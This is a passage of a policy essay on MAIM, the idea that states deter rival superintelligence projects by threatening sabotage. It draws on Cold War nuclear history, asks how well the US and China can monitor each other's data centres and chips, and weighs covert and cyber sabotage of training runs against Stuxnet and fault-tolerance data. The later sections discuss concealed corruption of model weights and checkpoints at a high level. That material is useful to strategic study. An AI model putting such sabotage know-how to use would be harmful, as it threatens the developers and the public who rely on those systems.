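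The political leadership heard the same message in 1972, the year of the ABM Treaty. The General Staff staged an exercise that simulated an American attack that caused roughly 80 million Soviet casualties and crippled 85% of industry. Leonid Brezhnev, the general secretary, had to authorise a simulated counterattack with a real launch button. A Soviet general who took part remembered him as "shaken and pale", repeatedly asking the defence minister for assurances that nothing would really happen.

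Officials then suppressed the results. For the next decade, analysts adjusted their models to make nuclear war look more bearable, for instance by assuming that more warheads would fail to explode. The Soviet arsenal grew faster in the 1970s than at any other time in the Cold War. Milne thinks the leadership accepted lasting vulnerability only in the 1980s, up to twenty years after it became a fact.

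By the late 1960s the Soviet military accepted that nuclear forces were there partly to deter, and its high command believed it had to avoid nuclear war at all costs, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Outsiders could not see this clearly. In 1980 The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View* described Western hawks and doves who could each cite quotations and statistics to support opposite readings of Soviet thinking.

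Some scholars take the arms control treaties as evidence that both governments had accepted mutual vulnerability, though a government may sign a treaty for other reasons. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a study of the strategic arms talks of the 1980s and early 1990s, argues that both superpowers spoke of "strategic stability" while Washington used the idea to shift the nuclear balance in its own favour.

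Brezhnev was terrified of launching missiles, and his fear did not depend on a theory of stalemate. The Soviet case therefore supports the idea that a standoff can restrain leaders who do not acknowledge it. But it restrained them only from using their weapons, and both sides kept building more. This is a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, who expect MAIM to hold back superintelligence much as MAD "restrained the nuclear arms race". Under MAIM, states have to fear building superintelligence at all. They would also have to fear something nobody has seen, whereas Brezhnev knew what had happened to Hiroshima.

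### A fact or a policy?

The best-known argument that leaders' opinions hardly mattered is in *The meaning of the nuclear revolution* (1989), by the political scientist Robert Jervis. He held that MAD was "a fact, not a policy", a claim that Long quotes in order to dispute. Jervis argued that if one superpower spent heavily on ways to destroy the other's missiles, the other could restore its ability to retaliate for much less money. Trying to escape mutual vulnerability was therefore futile, so crises should be rare and neither side should press its advantages very hard.

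The superpowers competed fiercely anyway. A War on the Rocks reviewer who had studied under Charles Glaser, another leading proponent of the theory, admitted to long-held doubts and asked why leaders had taken no comfort in MAD.

Brendan Green and Long answered in "The MAD Who Wasn't There" that Soviet leaders did not regard the stalemate as secure. Long's more recent essay focuses on the theory's condition that both powers have the wealth and technical ability to keep up. By the mid-1980s the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had been spending 16–18% of its output on defence, probably at least double the American share. Soviet missile submarines were vulnerable even in waters close to home, and American missiles were becoming more accurate. Long writes that by the early 1980s Soviet leaders were acutely afraid of losing their ability to retaliate. In *The Revolution that Failed*, Green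 challenges the theory as a whole. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11* sums up the book's answer as "nuclear competition pays", meaning that a stalemate is fragile, so states have good reasons to seek an advantage.

A reader who replied to Long strongly disagreed. The reader argued that the Soviet Union could easily have kept a retaliatory force, but its leaders wanted to match the United States, which was much harder. They feared that Americans would come to believe they could fight and win a nuclear war.

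The arms race may also have had causes unrelated to strategy. In the *Book Review Roundtable* on Green's book, Scott Sagan argues for giving more weight to organisations and bureaucracies. Milne's evidence supports him. Soviet design bureaus needed orders to stay open, and the Soviet Union ended up with at least 11 types of intercontinental missile in 20 variants, while the United States had 4 types in 6 variants. If industry's need for orders drove the build-up, then the build-up is weak evidence of whether the stalemate was fragile.

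Jervis was probably right that the Soviet Union could have retaliated throughout, but Green and Long's evidence still counts against the strongest version of his view. Leaders who doubt that they can retaliate may behave dangerously even if they are wrong. One side's fear can also spread to the other. Podvig (2008) describes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* how the Soviet build-up of the 1970s made Americans feel increasingly vulnerable, and Washington responded with a massive build-up of its own.

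Jervis's argument applies to AI only if sabotage stays cheaper than protection against it. In that case, a state that tried to protect its project would waste its money, whatever it believed about MAIM. Today's data centres are vulnerable, but that doesn't show that sabotage will stay cheaper once a government seriously tries to protect its own.

### Should Washington admit that China can retaliate?

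The United States and China also have a nuclear standoff, which one side has been reluctant to acknowledge. Milne modelled a nuclear war between them with the forces she expected them to have in 2018. China could inflict unacceptable damage in most scenarios, but the American arsenal was so much larger that some outcomes might still have favoured the United States. She also interviewed 24 American and Chinese experts and former officials in 2015. They generally agreed that mutual vulnerability existed, but not on whether it would last.

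American policy at the time promised "strategic stability" with China without accepting or rejecting mutual vulnerability. Supporters of accepting it openly argue that China takes American silence as a sign that Washington wants the ability to destroy China's deterrent, or at least wants to keep that option open, which gives Chinese leaders a reason to build more weapons. Opponents argue that if Washington accepted it, Chinese leaders might conclude that the two nuclear arsenals deter each other's use, leaving China free to fight a limited conventional war. China has greatly expanded its arsenal since then, so the vulnerability is harder to deny, but the argument over acknowledging it is about how Beijing would react.

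The dispute suggests one reason why common knowledge about AI might be hard to reach. Everyone involved understood what nuclear weapons could do, and experts on both sides agreed about the basic situation, but Washington still saw reasons not to acknowledge it. It might have similar reasons not to admit that China could stop an American AI project.

### Does MAIM turn the nuclear case upside down?

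Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". Nuclear stability rested on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, whereas MAIM would have both sides always be ready to strike first.

The difference is clearest when a state protects itself. In the 1970s Soviet engineers reinforced their missile silos to withstand about 735 pounds of blast pressure per square inch, up from around 30. This made an American first strike less attractive and gave Moscow less reason to rush into its own. Reinforcing an AI data centre would have the opposite effect under MAIM, since the threat of sabotage works only while the data centre is exposed. A rival that saw construction begin would have a reason to attack before it was finished.

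The ABM Treaty is a better parallel because it did leave cities exposed. That discouraged a first strike, since destroying the other side's cities would not have made the attacker any safer and would have brought terrible retaliation. But a data centre that is about to produce superintelligence is itself the danger, so a rival could gain a great deal by destroying it. Leaving it exposed therefore invites a first strike whenever a government becomes frightened enough.

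Mazarr makes the Cold War sound simpler than it was. He acknowledges that both sides toyed with weapons for a first strike, but says that senior political leaders always recognised the futility of large-scale nuclear attacks. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kennedy's officials worked out a limited first strike that they thought had a fair chance of substantial success. Their estimates of American losses ranged from negligible to 75% of the population. The stalemate was not yet complete, but such uncertainty gave Kennedy good reason not to attack, and he never ordered the strike. This suggests that a threat can deter without being certain to work, which helps the case for MAIM. But Kennedy was deterred by the chance of losing most of his country, and a state that risks only its AI project has much less to fear.

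Hendrycks and Khoja told earlier critics that MAIM is about prevention and resembles American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That answer also applies to Mazarr's objection. They describe the comparison with MAD as a teaching aid and say the case for MAIM rests on the particular features of AI. They also ask less of MAIM than of MAD, because MAIM has to hold off dangerous projects and the conflict they would cause only for some years, until states can move to a standoff they can verify.

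This is a fair answer to the charge of inversion, but it means that MAD's record of success is no longer evidence for MAIM. The relevant record is that of attacks on nuclear programmes, which is much less encouraging.

### Stopping a rival's bomb

Great powers have considered preventive attacks on each other's nuclear programmes but held back. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 and did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, although Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. In a 1958 briefing among the subcommittee's papers, the air force acknowledged that American policy ruled out preventive war.

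China came closer to being attacked. American officials were worried about its nuclear programme by the early 1960s. Temple University lists a collection of documents that includes a 1961 air force memorandum on the long-range Chinese threat and a 1962 plan to influence world opinion about a Chinese nuclear test. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964 Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the following month.

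Hendrycks and colleagues rightly cite this episode as evidence that fear of a rival's rise can make leaders contemplate extreme measures. But the United States was far stronger than China, which had no nuclear weapons, and still let China acquire them. The threat did not deter China, and it was not mutual, since China had no means of disabling the American programme. An advocate of MAIM could reply that Johnson thought he could live with a Chinese bomb, and that no president could live with Chinese superintelligence. That may be true, but it is a forecast about how leaders will see superintelligence, and the precedent does not support it.

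Governments do sometimes carry out preventive attacks, as Israel and the United States did against Iran. Years of sanctions, threats and sabotage, including the Stuxnet computer worm, had failed to stop Iran from enriching uranium. By the spring of 2025 it had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and other targets on 13 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire took hold.

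The threat of attack may have had some effect before the strikes. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon, and fear could be one reason. But Iran had taken most of the steps towards one, and it was bombed even though it had not taken the last. Another government might conclude that staying just below a red line offers little protection, and so have less reason to stop there. Three months after the strikes, Hendrycks and Khoja called American action against the programme "ongoing", which is a sign that deterrence had failed.

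The Iranian standoff was not mutual either. Iran could hurt its attackers, but it could not disable their nuclear programmes and had no nuclear weapons. Russia and China condemned the American strikes but did not fight on Iran's side. The United States therefore took a far smaller risk than it would by bombing Chinese data centres, or than China would by bombing American ones.

The nuclear stalemate could exist before leaders recognised it because anyone who misjudged it and attacked would still have been hit by the surviving missiles. Commanders did not need a theory of MAD to fire back. A threat of preventive attack does depend on recognition, because a state holds back only if it already expects to be attacked. In 1964 China's nuclear sites were vulnerable and the Americans had discussed attacking them, but China built the bomb anyway.

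## Can the United States and China see each other's AI projects well enough?

To stop a rival's bid for superintelligence, a government must first find out where the rival's computing power is, what the rival is training or automating there, and how close that work is to a dangerous threshold. Outsiders have become good at finding data centers, but they know far less about the work inside them.

### Where the computing power is

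Large AI data centres are hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI tracks them with commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements. According to its *Methodology*, an analyst can tell a data centre from a warehouse or factory by its cooling units, backup generators and electrical substation, and can estimate how much electricity its computers can use from the number and size of the cooling fans. For one Google building in Omaha, this calculation gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

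By late 2026 Epoch AI covered 99 sites, whose computers can together draw 15.7 gigawatts. The table lists the three sites that can draw the most power and a large Chinese one. It gives computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance.

| Data centre | Chip owner | Power for computers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
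| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 |

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how closely a private group can follow a Chinese project. To work out when individual buildings opened, the analysts used the coloured streaks that spinning fans leave in satellite images and, in one case, cars parked out front. They learned from a local government announcement that another building was nearly ready.

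Outside analysts still miss much of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of it, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss, and Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside. Analysts once put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because they mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another. A government with its own satellites and intercepted messages should do better.

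Chip sales provide a check on total computing power. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to over 15 million H100s. The figure is based on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Customs records help show where the chips went. About 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

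The Chinese figure is less certain because smugglers have brought in chips that American export controls forbid. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's computing power. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Its ends differ by 1.3 million, which is nearly the capacity of Colossus 2 and 16 times that of Horinger.

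Investigators can narrow this a little. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and other data to identify 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought, but these are a tiny part of the total.

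A hidden stock of chips is less worrying if it is scattered among many buyers. Anyone who gathered a million chips in one place would need a power supply and cooling system that a satellite could probably see. Each government can therefore expect to find the other's largest sites. China has the easier task because many American local governments publish permits online and American companies like to talk about their data centres.

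### What the machines are doing

From above, a data centre looks much the same whether its chips are answering customers' questions, training a new model or running thousands of AI agents that do research. Moving fans show only that the computers are on. Electricity records might reveal more, since power use should fall at night when the chips serve customers but not when they train a model. However, a company can mix both kinds of work at one site.

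Outsiders often cannot even tell whose AI work a data center is running. AI companies rent chips from cloud providers under contracts that are frequently secret, and Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as that site's user but marks this as "speculative". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains how to estimate OpenAI's total computing power from the company's annual power figures, but that total doesn't show what OpenAI uses the computing power for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like a rule that makes sellers check their customers.

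People inside an AI project can reveal things that satellite images don't show. In August 2026, a transcript leaked in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the company's computing infrastructure, its training methods and Huawei's AI systems. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* calls the transcript unusually specific. Tech Buzz China's analysts still had to compare the claims with technical papers and supply-chain data to judge what DeepSeek could realistically do. A spy's report would need the same checking, and MIRI warns that foreign developers' private opinions are hard to interpret from a distance.

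The best-known case of AI theft is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he took thousands of pages about Google's AI technology for China's benefit. In August the judge acquitted Ding of espionage but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

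The judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and saw too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The American government still treats the case as a matter between states, and in October it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to Ding, as Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* adds that Ding is appealing.

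The case is weak evidence that Beijing had access to Google's secrets, but better evidence that it could get it, since a disorganised amateur left with thousands of pages. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had fallen behind China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Hendrycks and Khoja had already written in 2025 that well-resourced nations could easily access most laboratories' information. They wrote as outsiders, and laboratories may have improved their security since, but the people who know a laboratory's security best have good reasons not to discuss it.

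### Copying a model's answers

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It describes millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It says the companies got around American restrictions through resellers known as transfer stations, and that teams of developers shared premium subscriptions.

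This is impressive access to American products, but a poor way to monitor an American project. Suppose a Chinese company sends a million programming problems to an American model and trains its own model on the replies. The company learns how the American model solves such problems, and some of the intermediate steps if it can extract the model's written reasoning. It does not get the weights or the training code, and it cannot see how many chips the developer is using or what the developer plans next.

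A distiller can also copy only the models a developer offers to customers, and developers release models after training them. A laboratory that began an intelligence recursion could keep the resulting systems for itself, while its rivals went on copying an older model. They might notice that new releases had stopped, but that could have an ordinary cause, such as a failed training run.

The advisory is also evidence of what Washington can see. The agencies write that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model, and that MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, for its own software development. Knowing which data went into which Chinese model is real intelligence, though some of it could have come from the American companies, which can see requests arriving on their own servers.

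It is also less precise than it looks. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. A government choosing a target for sabotage would need to get such details right.

### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek's release of R1 was the closest thing yet to a public test of whether American intelligence can tell how advanced a Chinese laboratory is. DeepSeek, which belongs to a Chinese hedge fund, released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a model that reasons step by step, in January 2025. The company said R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks and that it had spent far less than American laboratories. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 18%, a loss of $589 billion in market value, according to Mok in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.

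Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by what DeepSeek had achieved. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* infers that the intelligence agencies had not warned them. There had been earlier signs of the company's progress. Chinese media had published admiring profiles of it since 2023, which covered its ambition to build AGI. Private analysts had written about its abilities. Its home city, Hangzhou, ran the country's largest scheme to help developers pay for computing power. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as the autumn of 2024.

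American intelligence agencies were apparently limited more by inattention than by a lack of access. Most of their collectors and analysts still worked on traditional threats, and analysts who wanted to talk to an American technology company faced onerous paperwork. Tim Fist, a technology-policy researcher, told a congressional committee that the first American reaction to DeepSeek relied entirely on the company's own analysis of its model. He wanted a dedicated team that could predict what models would be able to do before their release.

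This is limited evidence, because the agencies' files are secret and they may have known more than officials admitted. Also, no president had told them that national survival depended on watching DeepSeek. They could learn a good deal once they looked. By June 2025 a senior official was telling Reuters that the company was helping China's military and had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek aids China’s military and evaded export controls, US official says*. But DeepSeek published its work, which made it easier to study than a project that a government wanted to hide.

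In their 2026 advisory, the agencies call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data that DeepSeek took from American models. If they are right, many people underestimated DeepSeek before January 2025 and then overestimated its efficiency.

Intelligence services have missed events as big as India's nuclear tests in 1998 and the Soviet deployment of missiles to Cuba in 1962, both of which the Hoover Institution (2026) counts as strategic surprises. Americans knew that the Soviet Union had such missiles but did not expect Soviet leaders to risk sending them to Cuba. Likewise, Washington would not learn from a full inventory of China's chips that Chinese leaders had decided to bid for dominance.

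### False alarms and missed warnings

Jason Ross Arnold's essay for AI Frontiers gives four reasons to expect such mistakes under MAIM. His main complaint is that states will watch the wrong things. They can count chips, computing power and data centres, but progress may come from new algorithms, model designs or ways to learn from less data. Mike Kuiken, a member of a US commission on China, told The Washington Times (2025) that export controls were pushing Chinese engineers to look for alternative paths to AGI. American analysts who look for projects that resemble American ones might therefore miss a Chinese one.

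Arnold also worries that a laboratory might make a breakthrough before its rival clearly understands the last one. Even AI's physical infrastructure, which changes more slowly, is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so an intelligence estimate can be badly out of date before a government finishes debating it.

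Arnold's third problem is decentralisation. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on leading models, some with several sites, and doubts that either country's spies can monitor so many sites. He may be too pessimistic. The largest sites are growing fast, and although nobody knows whether a recursion would need one of them, one that did would be easier to follow than one that ran on rented chips in 20 places.

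The last problem is that spying gives each side a reason to become more secretive. An agent who can report how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also steal its work, and the victim cannot tell which the agent came to do. Each side might also spread false information to make its own progress look slower, and the other side would then trust its spies less.

Either country could raise a false alarm or miss a real threat. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and order sabotage. He also imagines them overlooking a powerful new model design until it is too late. Without better evidence, an analyst can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

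Reducing false alarms can mean missing more real recursions. Suppose, hypothetically, that a rival has 20 large AI projects, one of which is a recursion. An intelligence service has a 90% chance of recognising the recursion and a 10% chance of mistaking each of the other 19 for one. It should expect 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so only about a third of its alarms would be right. Requiring stronger evidence might cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, so that most alarms would be right, but the service might then miss the recursion half the time.

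If each government thinks the other will attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack first. Arnold thinks a state that fears permanent domination may prefer acting on poor evidence to waiting.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race for superintelligence rather than MAIM. They are right that two frightened governments would misread each other even if no one had written about MAIM, and they can fairly say that talks and inspections would help. These points support MAIM as a recommendation, but they don't support the claim that the standoff already exists, because a threat to sabotage a project is weaker if a rival might not notice the project.

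How much poor visibility weakens deterrence depends on what the racing state believes. Suppose a state would gain 100 from superintelligence, the project costs 10, and the state thinks sabotage would end the project nine times in ten. If it is certain that its rival will notice and act, racing gains it nothing on average. If it sees a 40% chance of going unnoticed, racing gains it 36 on average. But a state can be deterred without proof that its rival can see its project. A government whose companies keep losing secrets may assume it is being closely watched and hold back, even if its rival is confused about what it sees.

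### Who has the better view?

Arnold thinks China can monitor American AI projects more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones. The United States is an open society with many private laboratories, whose security he called "shockingly lax" in 2025, though he saw some signs of improvement. Chinese companies have close ties to their government and must help it on demand, and it can watch people and organisations with few legal restrictions. American spies would therefore find it much harder to get inside a Chinese laboratory.

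The United States has one large advantage because leading Chinese companies often publish their models' weights. American engineers can download these models, test them and examine how they work internally, whereas Chinese engineers can usually only send questions to the best American models. But Chinese companies publish weights voluntarily, and only after a model has been built. If China's government became seriously worried about sabotage, it could tell them to stop.

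Published models may also give a false picture of the gap between the two countries. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* cites estimates that open Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to seven months. In the article, Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec points out that China also runs models that are not public, so outsiders have "limited visibility into their true capabilities". American laboratories can also hold models back. Each government can therefore compare its own secret work with the other's published work and conclude that it is further ahead than it is. A nervous government can just as easily make the opposite mistake and assume that the other's secret work is as advanced as it fears.

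### Would anyone notice fully automated research?

MAIM requires a state to notice a rival's recursion, not to know everything about the rival's laboratories. Hendrycks has argued that a recursion would "likely take months and be discernible". If so, the state would have time to gather more evidence, and the difficulty of ranking ordinary models would matter less.

Even months of warning might not be enough. Chinese journalists had been writing about DeepSeek for more than a year before R1 appeared, and American leaders were still surprised. How quickly AI could speed up its own development is also uncertain. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has discussed what would happen if AI let researchers do a decade's work "in a year, or a month". A rival that needed three months to agree on an attack could still act in time at the first pace, but at the second it would be about 30 years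 of research behind.

An outside observer might not notice a recursion, because it could run on chips a company already owned, in buildings that satellites had photographed many times. The company might move chips away from its customers, publish less or release a much better model than expected, but each of these could also have an ordinary explanation.

Outsiders learn about automation inside AI laboratories mostly from the laboratories themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and they quote executives who discuss it openly. American agencies could report that MiniMax was using AI to write and refine its software, but MiniMax was using an American product, and the agencies might have had nothing to report if it had used a Chinese one.

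None of this shows how much of the research still depends on people, which determines whether a project has crossed the red line. If AI takes over the research gradually, outsiders may not see a change in any particular week.

Employees would probably know if their laboratory handed its research to machines, because hundreds of their jobs would change, and some of them would talk to friends, journalists or foreign agents. Human sources are therefore a rival's best hope of a timely warning. China probably has better access to such sources in American laboratories than the United States has in Chinese ones. China would be more likely to learn of such a change in time, so the United States should have more reason to fear sabotage.

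## Can they disable each other's projects by covert or cyber means?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a government that learns of a rival's recursion to try secret methods of stopping it first. Insiders, some of them blackmailed, could tamper with training data, model weights or chip factories, and hackers could degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that wasn't enough, hackers could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power systems.

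Covert or cyber attacks might stop a project, delay it or just make it more expensive. Deterrence by denial depends mainly on stopping it, because a state that expects only a delay may decide to race anyway.

### What Stuxnet did to Iran

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of AI to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. George W. Bush's administration began the operation in 2006 and developed the worm with Israeli help, according to NTI's *Natanz Enrichment Complex*. Aanonsen (2025) writes in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* that Bush wanted an alternative to both negotiating with Iran and supporting an Israeli airstrike.

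The plant enriches uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin at supersonic speeds. Stuxnet changed their speed until many of them broke. Meanwhile, the control room showed normal readings recorded weeks earlier, and the managers blamed the breakages on human error.

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, or 11 to 12% of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak. Up to 10% of these machines broke each year anyway, so Stuxnet seems to have caused about a year's worth of breakages in a few months. Most of the visible damage was in one section of the plant, while another section had no obvious damage, possibly because it used equipment that Stuxnet was not designed to attack.

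Iran recovered quickly from the cyberattack. Warrick reported in *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack*, for The Washington Post, that United Nations cameras recorded workers carrying broken centrifuges out of the plant and bringing in hundreds of new ones. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose while Iran was replacing the machines. Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute.

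Experts disagree about how long the Stuxnet worm delayed Iran's nuclear programme. Some officials in Barack Obama's administration put the delay at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka's RUSI Journal article *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* argues that the evidence easily refutes the claim that Stuxnet stalled the programme. Barzashka accepts that enrichment might have grown even faster without the worm, but she argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* that Iran benefited overall, because it guarded its plants more carefully while the rest of the world thought it had suffered a major setback.

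Stuxnet could have delayed Iran even though the stockpile grew, since nobody knows how much uranium Iran would otherwise have enriched. Albright and colleagues noted that the centrifuges were producing far less than their designers intended. Iran also had a limited supply of some of the metals it needed for replacements. The worm probably slowed the plant's expansion, but two years looks like an overestimate of the delay because production kept rising after the attack.

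The saboteurs also had to strike repeatedly. In July 2020 an explosion and fire destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, and another explosion and a blackout followed in April 2021, according to The Intercept (2021). By October 2022 Iran had 4,000 advanced centrifuges across its enrichment sites. Diplomacy had done more than the Stuxnet worm to shrink the Natanz plant, since in 2015 Iran agreed to remove about two-thirds of the centrifuges there in return for relief from sanctions.

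### How training runs survive ordinary failures

Large training runs break down constantly, and AI developers already recover by going back to a saved version of the model. As Abecassis argued for MIRI, they could undo sabotage the same way.

Engineers at a Chinese and an American company have published figures on how well this works for ordinary faults. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that kept a three-month training run on 9,600 chips doing useful work up to 97% of the time. The system can save the model after every training step with less than 0.9% overhead, and it spreads the backups so that a single failure is unlikely to destroy them all. If it can't identify the faulty machine, it removes a whole group of machines that might be at fault and continues training.

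*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for a run on about 32,000 chips at Meta. Larger runs fail more often. With 100,000 chips, something fails every 18 minutes, or about 80 times a day. If the whole run has to stop for ten minutes each time, only eight minutes in every 18 are left for training. So Meta's engineers divided the chips into groups, and when one group has to restart, the others can keep training.

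| Training run | What restarts after a failure | Time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, about 32,000 chips | Everything | 95–97% |
| Meta, about 100,000 chips | Everything | 44% |
| Meta, about 100,000 chips | Only the affected group | 80% |

Engineers already fix crashed machines many times a day, so if a saboteur crashed a few more, the developer would lose some money but very little time.

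Faults that corrupt the calculations without stopping them do more harm. The machines in a training run keep combining their results, so one machine's error can spread through the whole model. Meta traced 37 interruptions of this kind to seven faulty servers, and finding the cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion parameters had jumped to absurd values. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of testing to find the chips responsible for such an error. These searches were still short compared with a run that lasts months.

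### Would deliberate damage be harder to repair?

The companies' figures come from accidents, but sabotage can be concealed, as when Stuxnet hid its effects from the people running the plant. Meta tested its diagnostic tool by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and the tool found the right server 97.8% of the time. But those failures froze the training runs, so engineers knew at once that something was wrong. A skilled saboteur might corrupt a model too subtly for anyone to look for a cause, or damage the saved versions as well.

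Hendrycks and colleagues think the unpredictability of training would help hide sabotage, because developers might mistake a sabotaged model for one that had simply turned out badly. ByteDance's records give this some support. Its engineers interrupted training jobs 9,582 times in three months to change code or data, which accounted for 17% of all recorded incidents. When a job fails after such a change, they struggle to tell whether the new code or a faulty machine caused the failure.

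The saboteur would face the same uncertainty. A government that secretly degraded a rival's training run might have to wait months to learn whether the attack had worked, and might then find that the model was no worse. Waiting that long would be very risky if the government believed that a recursion had begun.

A recursion might also offer fewer good targets than one long training run. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that large runs could be relatively easy to sabotage, but that nations might get little warning if a small amount of further training on an existing model were enough. A recursion could include thousands of short experiments, so ruining a few would achieve little. A saboteur would need to keep the whole research system disrupted.

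Destroying the chips would do more lasting damage, but Abecassis doubts that malicious code could reach enough of them. An AI project may use several kinds of hardware in data centres with different operators, and staff could switch off the power once they noticed the attack. Stuxnet had similar trouble at a single plant. But a data centre often contains many thousands of identical chips, so this variety protects a project much less if it depends on one huge site.

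### Laboratory security and chip supplies

Getting into a laboratory's network may be easier than doing lasting damage there. Hendrycks and Khoja noted that most laboratories had lax security in 2025, and even Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to.

Developers have not claimed to be safe from the strongest states. When Anthropic adopted stricter security rules in May 2025, it said the rules were not meant to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company with new methods or recruited its staff. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) set out five levels of security, the highest of which would withstand the most capable states' top-priority operations. RAND expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach that level.

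This is good evidence that a determined state could get access, but sabotage is more demanding than stealing the weights, which only have to be copied once. A saboteur has to change something important without being noticed, or do so much damage that the developer can't recover quickly.

Stealing a rival's model weights could still weaken its bid for dominance. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney says this is arguably a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. The victim's project would continue, but the victim would no longer have the only copy of its best model. Theft would help China less if progress depended on running huge numbers of AI systems as researchers, since the United States has far more chips.

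The other weakness that Hendrycks and Khoja stress is a rival's chip supply. Blocking it would delay new data centres, but a developer could keep using the chips it already had. American export controls have made it much harder for China to get the best chips, but smugglers have still brought in hundreds of thousands. An embargo would work best if it began years before a recursion, and would come too late for a government that had just discovered one.

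### What the two governments are known to have done

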